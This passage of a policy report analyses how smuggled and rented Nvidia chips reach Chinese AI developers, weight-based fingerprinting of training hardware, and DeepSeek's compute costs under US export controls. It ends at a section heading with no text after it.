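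Epoch AI's total also depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that reporters and prosecutors have found. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total is 1.25 times the number found if that share is 80 per cent, and ten times the number found if it is 10 per cent.

The list of allegations adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from two sets of allegations, one against people connected to the American server maker Super Micro and the other against the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI counted both before any court had ruled on them.

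Nvidia disputes that smuggling happens on this scale. It told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are.

### Trade figures and traced shipments

An Epoch AI analysis published in September 2026 found trade figures consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of advanced chips into China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India, which cites the Indian Express. That would be about 120,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's case list. The smuggling estimate is inferred from trade data rather than from shipments tracked to China.

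TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.9 billion in all of 2024. Import figures alone don't show how many of these chips stayed in the country. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and Tom's Hardware suggests that companies were stockpiling before the Biden administration's worldwide chip limits were due to take effect that May.

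The shipments researchers have traced individually are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips the records explicitly mention.

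Press investigations fall between these extremes. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper relied on contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the sales. Epoch AI converts the sum to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, but warns that some of these chips may also appear in the Super Micro case.

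### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Court cases provide firmer evidence than models, but most of the figures are still allegations.

| Case | Quantity | Type of evidence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| People connected to Super Micro | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Official allegation; co-founder pleaded not guilty |
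| Three people in Singapore | Server transactions worth $390 million | Official allegation; fraud charges, February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Allegation listed by Epoch AI |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Allegation listed by Epoch AI |

Hao Global and its founder, a Houston businessman, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, puts the number at 1,776 chips, which is less than 0.3 per cent of its median estimate for all smuggling.

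The Super Micro case is far larger. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected to the company in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the defendants supplied servers to a Southeast Asian company acting as a front for buyers in China. Fortune (2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name Super Micro itself in the case.

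Epoch AI counts the $2.5 billion of servers as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. However, it notes that prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. At the same price for computing power, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Elsewhere, they allege that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

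BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second federal case in March 2026, over a scheme worth about $170 million. In Singapore, police arrested three people suspected of diverting servers in a $390 million case. Two entries on Epoch AI's list also total $390 million, for about 15,600 H100s, so they probably describe the same servers.

Seizures account for even fewer chips. Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million in October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They suspect the same syndicate of at least four other attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. The seizures are worth just over $25 million in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Officials have not said where the servers were going,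 but China is the most likely destination.

Smuggling continues partly because it is profitable. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, when BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former US official Chris McGuire expects the new licences for Malaysia and its neighbours to push smugglers into other countries.

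### Megaspeed

Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to the Associated Press (2026). US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China, which the company denies.

Press reports provide the main figures. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed may have diverted the remaining 50,000, which Epoch AI counts as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most of them seem to be Blackwell chips.

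But a gap in an inventory does not prove smuggling. The missing chips could have been in storage, for example, or at a site that Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI allows for this by including zero in its range for the number of chips diverted.

Renting the other 86,000 chips to Chinese companies was probably lawful under the usual reading of the rules at the time. But McGuire thinks the government could pursue Megaspeed for its rental business alone if BIS enforces its reinterpretation of the October 2023 rule.

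The Wall Street Journal found in business records that Megaspeed ordered nearly $12 billion of advanced Nvidia chips for Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025, Outlook India reports. The orders covered several hundred thousand processors, but the records did not confirm how many arrived, so the orders are better evidence of Chinese demand than of how many chips Megaspeed had.

Bloomberg has also reported that a company linked to a former Megaspeed executive was involved in smuggling chips to a data centre in Shanghai, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. This press report concerns a separate company and does not establish what happened to Megaspeed's own chips.

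Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled American technology. The listing is an administrative decision, not a court finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

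### Renting abroad

Companies can rent chips abroad without using a large cloud provider. In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the company had rented 300 Nvidia servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the company had 2,400 chips. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

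ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has access to far more. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Chinese companies such as ByteDance have "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies. Press reports, not a court or regulator, put one installation for ByteDance in Malaysia at about 36,000 Blackwell chips. If they are B200s, they have the processing power of about 82,000 H100s, more than 100 times the November rule's licensing threshold.

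ChinaTalk estimates that renting abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before the November rule. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the compute inside China came from smuggled chips. If both estimates are right, about 40 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies was rented abroad, 20 per cent was smuggled, and the rest came from chips that were bought legally or made by Chinese companies.

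The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and each could be far off. But even at the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling would have supplied only about 35 per cent of the total on this calculation, so rental was probably the larger channel. The November rule could therefore matter more than any single smuggling case, if BIS enforces it and Chinese companies can't rent the same amount elsewhere.

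### The allegation against Moonshot AI

In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, of using chips that the United States bans from export to China. Fernholz reports that Kratsios cited US intelligence. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had used more GB300s in Thailand, possibly to train its models. Outlook India's account does not give the number of chips or a response from Moonshot.

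If Moonshot obtained its own GB300 servers, someone probably broke the US rule on sales to Chinese-owned companies. Renting GB300s from a data centre in Thailand could have been legal. Researchers have since found traces of Blackwell hardware in Kimi's published weights, but these do not show where the chips were or whether Moonshot owned them.

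## Whether smuggled and rented chips are enough for a frontier training run

Whether smuggled and rented chips are enough depends on the model. A competitive open-weight model takes perhaps a few thousand modern chips, and there is now good technical evidence that Chinese developers have used such chips for their newest models. Matching the largest known run would take roughly 30 times as many chips working together, which is much harder to arrange through smugglers or foreign data centres.

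### Reading the hardware from published weights

More than 40 per cent of models come with no public sign of which chips trained them, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, found a way to identify the chips from a model's weights. He published the results on 12 November 2026 in the nonprofit's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

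Before training begins, a developer fills the model with random numbers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* explains that an algorithm called Philox generates these from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed and hardware layout, Philox always produces the same values.

A GPU divides this work among threads, which are small sequences of calculations that run in parallel. The number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100, H200 and H800 have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

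Each core runs 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, so an H100 has 270,336 threads and a B200 has 303,104. Each thread fills one position in the list of starting weights, and then all the threads begin a second round, at position 270,337 on the H100 and position 303,105 on the B200. If a developer uses the same seed on both chips, the two lists are therefore identical for the first 270,336 weights and different afterwards.

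Training then changes the weights, so a starting value can't be recovered from a single trained weight. But the changes have little to do with the random starting value, so a trained weight is roughly a faded copy of that value plus what the model learned. Researchers can detect the faded copies by comparing millions of weights at once. They measure the match in sigma, which is how far a result is above random variation. For a faint match, this is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of weights, so a correlation of only 0.005 across 100 million weights gives 50 sigma.

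The researchers did not know which seeds the developers had used, so they searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. With that many, some will match well by luck. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best match by luck would be about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious, since the usual formula for 6 trillion independent draws gives about 7.3. For six models from four Chinese developers, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reached 20. When the researchers changed the core and thread counts, the results no longer matched.

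They also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. One was Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia says it trained partly on GB200s and which the method matched to a chip with 152 cores. This is encouraging, but a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8 per cent of the time. The group also repeated its check on real Blackwell hardware for two of the six models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the match held.

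For each of the six models, the table gives a separate estimate of how many Blackwell chips the developer needed for its final training run. The last column compares that estimate with the November 2026 threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, treating every chip as a B200.

| Model | Released | Cores | Chips, best estimate | Range | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 3–4.5 |
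| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 6–7.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 6–9 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | 152 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 3.3–5 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | None given | None given | – |

Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, which would explain why it has no estimate of its own. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 still matched them in January 2026, as did Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash in August.

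### Where the weights started and where training ran

The fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that created the starting weights. It can't show where the chip was, who owned it or whether anyone broke the law. A Moonshot engineer could have produced the same pattern on a smuggled server in China or on one the company had lawfully rented in Thailand.

It also doesn't prove that the same chips did the training, because creating random numbers takes very little work and a developer could do it on one Blackwell server before training on other chips. Chinese-made chips probably didn't train most of these models. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Older Hopper chips are a more realistic alternative. Still, a developer would normally create the weights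 on the cluster it was about to use, and it would be odd for four companies to start doing otherwise within seven months of one another. Blackwell chips therefore probably did much of the training.

Kimi K3's fingerprint doesn't establish which chips Moonshot used for most of the training. The fingerprint matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 chips. That fits Michael Kratsios's allegation in July that Moonshot had used GB300s. But Moonshot reportedly had to connect many eight-chip servers across several data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Servers of that kind normally contain B200s or B300s. One of the accounts could be wrong, or Moonshot may have created the weights on a rack and done much of the training on smaller servers.

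The researchers have identified only one other possible source of the pattern, specially configured AMD hardware. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five models. The US also restricts exports of that hardware to China, so the AMD explanation would make little difference to the policy question.

A Hopper match is weaker evidence of which chips a company is using than a Blackwell match, because older weights keep the Hopper pattern even if the company continues training them on new chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, consists of Hopper-era weights with a small added part that matches the B200 or B300. The newest models the researchers could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. NDTV Profit's *Skirting US Curbs* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba was training models in Southeast Asian data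 centres with Nvidia's latest chips. The fingerprints of Alibaba's Qwen models are consistent with that report.

The method may not work for much longer. In February 2026, a senior US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its next model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If DeepSeek tried, it failed to remove the sign that this method detects. Now that the method is public, a developer can avoid detection by creating the starting weights on an ordinary computer processor. Researchers also can't test a model if its developer keeps the weights private.

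No independent group seems to have published a replication as of early December 2026. Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (2026) and other press accounts rely on the group's own results. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from the companies named. A replication should be fairly easy, since anyone can download the weights and rent a Blackwell chip. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat the fingerprints as strong evidence and any claim about how the companies used the chips as inference.

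### Enough for a strong open-weight model

Unemployment Labs estimated the chip counts by calculating each model's training compute with the 6ND formula and dividing it by the compute one Blackwell chip would deliver over the training run at 35 per cent utilisation. It assumed that training took two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048.

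The other estimates may still be imprecise despite one success. The highest figure for Ling-3.1-flash is 16 times the lowest, and The Vanguard USA reports that the researchers themselves lack confidence in the counts. No one can confirm from the weights how long training took or how efficiently the chips ran.

But the best estimates don't need to be very precise, because they make every one of these clusters small compared with the number of chips that smugglers and data centre operators have supplied. ByteDance's installation in Malaysia has about 36,000 Blackwell chips, enough for a dozen clusters of 3,000. Cost is unlikely to stop a large company either. At about $70,000 per chip, the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy, and much less to rent for three months.

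Smuggled and rented chips together are enough to train a model like Kimi K3, and probably several at the same time. The claim that too few chips get around the law therefore looks false for models of this size.

The November rule could change this if BIS enforces it. A customer renting exactly 12,000,000 TPP has about 333 B200s, which perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 35 per cent utilisation, in 90 days they would complete:

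7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Running 3,000 B200s for 60 days would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a rough estimate for Kimi K3. On the best estimates, all five clusters are above the threshold, so a data centre abroad would need a licence to rent one out. If the chips were B300s or GB300s, which have a higher TPP, the multiples in the table would be 50% higher.

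A developer willing to spend four to six months could train MiniMax-M3 on 250 to 300 B200s and stay below the threshold. On a cluster just under the threshold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take about half a year to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 would take more than a year, by which time competitors would have moved on to newer models. A licence requirement for rented chips could slow these developers considerably, but some of them might buy smuggled chips instead.

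### Enough to match the largest run

At least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, is the working figure for frontier scale in late 2026. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so it performs 36,000 ÷ 16 = 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. For a 90-day run at 35 per cent utilisation, a developer would need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 82,000 B200s

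At the 8-bit speed, about 41,000 chips would be enough. Developers can do much of the arithmetic in 8 bits but usually keep some sensitive steps at higher precision, so the real requirement lies between this figure and the higher-precision one.

The next table shows what various clusters could complete in 90 days on the same assumptions, if all their chips were B200s working on one model.

| Cluster | Chips | FLOP at 16-bit | FLOP at 8-bit |
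|---|---|---|---|
| A customer at the November threshold | 333 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Upper best estimate for Kimi K3 | 3,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cluster Moonshot discussed renting in Europe | 8,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance's installation in Malaysia | 36,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Tencent's lease from Oracle | 100,000 | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The Moonshot and Tencent figures come from press reports described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Moonshot discussed clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, which it wanted for serving users rather than for training.

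Rented chips are nearly enough for the largest run. ByteDance's installation could complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 200 days at the 16-bit speed, or about 100 days at the 8-bit speed. Tencent's leased chips are in several data centres, and the report does not specify their type. They would be more than enough if they were B200s in a single cluster, but if they are H200s, the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits.

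Neither company could easily devote all these chips to one run. Both have popular services to operate, and they would also need many chips for experiments before the final run.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which could match Grok 4's training compute in less than a month if they were all in one cluster. No one has alleged a smuggled cluster anywhere near that size. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a claim by six unnamed people that DeepSeek had thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, though Nvidia said it had no evidence of the secret data centres they described. Thousands of Blackwells would be about the right number to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but far too few for a run like Grok 4's.

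Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, matching the frontier a year after a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 340,000 B200s running for 90 days. ByteDance's present installation could do only about a tenth of that work in the same time. A Chinese developer would have to keep adding rented chips at the same pace, and the November rule now makes that harder. A cluster of 82,000 B200s has 245 times the computing power allowed without a licence, and a supplier would find it hard to claim it was unaware of a customer that large.

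A dangerous ability might not require the largest run. If it required 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would need about 16,000 B200s for 90 days, or 8,000 at the 8-bit speed. ByteDance's installation could already supply that, and so might the upper end of the range for Kimi K3. Smuggling and rental can therefore supply runs well above the size of the models now available for download, and some of the models that might be worth withholding could fall between that size and the limit of what smuggling and rental can supply.

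### Why scattered chips are worth less than a cluster

Ten thousand chips in one building can train a model that would be hard to train if the same chips were split into 200 small groups. During training, each chip calculates corrections to the model's weights from its share of the data, and the chips combine their corrections before taking the next step, so if one connection is slow, the chips on both sides of it sit idle.

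Nvidia deals with this in its largest systems by packing chips together. A GB200 rack joins 72 of them so closely that they can all work on a single problem, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X*. About half of the rack is networking equipment, and everything in it needs liquid cooling. Mixture-of-experts models benefit especially because different experts sit on different chips and data constantly passes between them.

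Racks like these are hard to smuggle. The Decoder describes dealers who took apart servers in Southeast Asia, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers because these are easier to transport and maintain. The chips within each server communicate quickly, but the buyer has to build its own network to connect the servers.

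Some racks have still reached China. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* cites a Bloomberg report about loan documents that placed a 72-chip GB300 rack and a GB200 system in the same Shanghai data centre. Kimi K3 would have needed about 28 to 42 such racks, by the best estimate. Four of the six fingerprinted models match rack-type chips, which may therefore point towards rental abroad, where a data centre can install whole racks openly. This evidence is only suggestive, because a developer needs just one rack to create the starting weights.

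Large clusters also break down often. A cluster of 82,000 chips would probably fail about five times as often as the 16,384-chip cluster Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Meta could get help from Nvidia, but the owner of smuggled chips can hardly send them back for repair and has to buy spares on the black market.

Those spares are expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 system priced at about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold for $2.8 million in China. The article calls it a rack, but the ordinary price suggests an eight-chip server. If so, the hardware for Kimi K3 would cost roughly $700 million to $1 billion on the black market, and 82,000 chips would cost nearly $29 billion. An order that large would probably raise the price further.

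A large cluster of smuggled chips would also be hard to keep secret. Mahadik cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that works out to about one kilowatt per smuggled GPU. At that rate, 82,000 chips would draw more than 80 megawatts and need a major grid connection. Chinese officials might tolerate the site, but foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it, and each additional shipment would give investigators another chance to trace the supplier. Smuggled chips are likely to end up scattered, partly because small groups of chips attract less attention.

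Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. The cards are mostly useful for simpler tasks, such as processing a user's prompt before a model answers it. Counting them greatly raises the total for China's computing power, but they add very little to its capacity to train a frontier model.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't assemble one large cluster can try to join several smaller ones. The amount of data that has to travel between them is a much bigger problem than the distance. Suppose Meta had split its Llama 3.1 cluster between two cities connected by a line carrying 100 gigabits per second. Each training step took about six seconds when Meta was processing 16 million tokens at a time. Sending a two-byte correction for each of the model's 405 billion parameters after every step would take about 65 seconds,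 so the chips would spend more than 90 per cent of their time waiting.

The developer could instead have each site train its own copy of the model for 100 steps before combining the results. The sites would train for ten minutes and then wait for about one, losing roughly a tenth of their time. They could avoid most of that wait by continuing to train while the data travels. But the two copies diverge until they are combined, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

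*Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) covers one such method, Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo. The researchers, who describe it as a step "towards a distributed free lunch", tested it on models with a few billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. If Moonshot trained K3 across several data centres, developers are already doing something similar at a much larger scale, though K3 still used far less training compute than Grok 4.

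Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than pretraining does. A small site can generate attempts at a problem, send back only the text, and receive updated weights only occasionally. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, small groups of smuggled chips become more useful. These chips can also run experiments or serve users, which frees a developer's best cluster for work that can't be done on small groups of chips.

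Splitting a run between sites therefore removes the need for one enormous building, but the developer still needs as many chips, and usually some more to make up for the losses. Splitting the run may not avoid the November rule either, since BIS counts linked data centres together if it learns of the link.

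## DeepSeek's open releases under US chip controls

DeepSeek's major releases all came after the United States first restricted chip sales to China, so the company is the best test so far of whether limiting chips can stop a capable developer from producing frontier models. Opponents cite DeepSeek's models as evidence that the controls don't work, while supporters cite its founder's complaints about access to chips.

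### What would count as success

By the strictest standard, the controls work only if DeepSeek has no model comparable to the best American ones. By looser standards, they work if its models arrive later, cost more to develop or serve fewer users than they otherwise would. A government competing with China might be content with any of these outcomes. Much of the disagreement about DeepSeek comes from people applying different standards to the same facts.

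Raising a developer's costs or limiting how many users it can serve does little to keep dangerous weights off the internet. Once a developer has paid for a model and published its weights, other people can download them without bearing that cost. A chip shortage can force DeepSeek to limit its own online service, but anyone else with enough chips can run the published weights. Delaying a model is more useful, provided that someone uses the extra time to prepare for what it can do.

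### The chips behind each model

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, previously ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The fund also had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants, according to Lily Yu's introduction to an interview with Liang. It most likely bought them before October 2022, when the US began requiring a licence to export them to China.

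DeepSeek then acquired H800s, which BIS restricted in October 2023. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia has confirmed the chips arrived before the restriction took effect.

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. In January 2025, it released R1, which it made by using reinforcement learning to teach the base version of V3 to reason through problems step by step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training used 512 H800s, after preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s. DeepSeek had not previously acknowledged owning A100s, according to CTV News.

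US officials gave Reuters a different account in June 2025, saying that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Examining V3's weights can't show which chips were used, because training on H100s and H800s leaves the same traces.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the full version in August. It did not disclose the training hardware at launch, according to Gizchina (2026), but the weights show signs of training on Blackwell chips. The table gives each model's pretraining compute, calculated with the 6ND formula.

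| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Undisclosed |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Undisclosed |

### Checking V3's figures

Many people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 with so little hardware. The company published enough in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) to check the claim in two ways. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, so the size and data give:

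6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reports 2.788 million GPU-hours of training. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Because the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pretraining, the best comparison is with the 2.664 million hours:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

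Each chip would therefore have performed about 340 trillion operations per second, or about 330 trillion using all 2.788 million hours. The first figure is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit speed and 17 per cent of its 8-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so its real utilisation was between the two. Meta got about 400 trillion from each H100 with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's rate would not be unusual. At 340 trillion operations per second, 2,048 chips would finish pretraining in 54 days, which matches the company's statement that it took less than two months.

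The two calculations agree, but both use numbers that DeepSeek supplied. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but the number of training tokens is harder to verify. Anyone who thinks V3 took far more compute would have to argue that DeepSeek understated the token count.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, though Llama performs no better. Llama also took about 11 times as many operations, mainly because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek therefore saved GPU-hours by needing fewer operations, not by getting more work out of each chip than Meta did.

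### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It noted in the same report that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The widely repeated claim that DeepSeek built V3 for $6 million leaves out this qualification.

The company's real costs were much higher. A cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million at $25,000 each, roughly the price of smuggled H100s in the cases described earlier, not counting buildings, electricity or staff. The failed experiments also used compute. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute spending as the final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute in total. The Decoder reports outside estimates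 of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the whole project.

The figure for R1 covers even less, because it excludes the cost of training the base model R1 was built on. Training an earlier version, R1-Zero, took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Preparing R1's training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

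The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) compares the $6 million cost of one DeepSeek training run with the billions that Meta, Google and Microsoft had spent as entire companies. A closer comparison is Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which would have cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's run was still much cheaper, but by a factor of 11 rather than several hundred.

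### What DeepSeek has said about its limits

In July 2024, five months before V3, an interviewer asked Liang whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. In The China Academy's translation, he replied, "Our challenge has never been money; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He was speaking to a Chinese outlet and had no obvious reason to overstate the effect of American policy, although the embargo was also a convenient explanation for any lag behind rivals.

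Liang also estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much compute as the world's best because of weaker designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. A Chinese developer would therefore need four times the compute for the same result. If he was right, a shortage of chips hurt Chinese developers more than it would have hurt American ones. But the gap came from technique, so DeepSeek could close it without buying more chips, and V3's efficiency suggests that it soon closed much of it.

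He also said that DeepSeek's employees could use its training clusters at any time without approval. This fits less well with a shortage, because a company severely short of chips would presumably ration them. Perhaps DeepSeek had enough chips for small experiments in 2024 but too few for the large run it wanted.

DeepSeek's later complaints are about having enough compute to serve users. When it launched V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Republic World's *China’s DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut*. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei began shipping large systems built on its new Ascend 950 chips in the second half of the year. Until then, South China Morning Post reports, DeepSeek expected limits on how much work the model could handle.

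However, a month after the launch, before those systems were due in large numbers, DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut on V4-Pro permanent. Either the shortage eased sooner than DeepSeek expected, or it was not the only reason for the launch price.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the amount of hardware needed. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for the text already processed.

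DeepSeek also reduced the model's dependence on fast links between chips. It divided the model's experts into small groups so that a chip can calculate with one group while the data for the next arrives. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong conventional software, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. For V4-Pro, the company calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and it advises chipmakers not to add more bandwidth than their chips need. Methods like this make limiting link speed, as the 2022 export rule did, a poor way to hold a developer back.

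### How the US government rates the models

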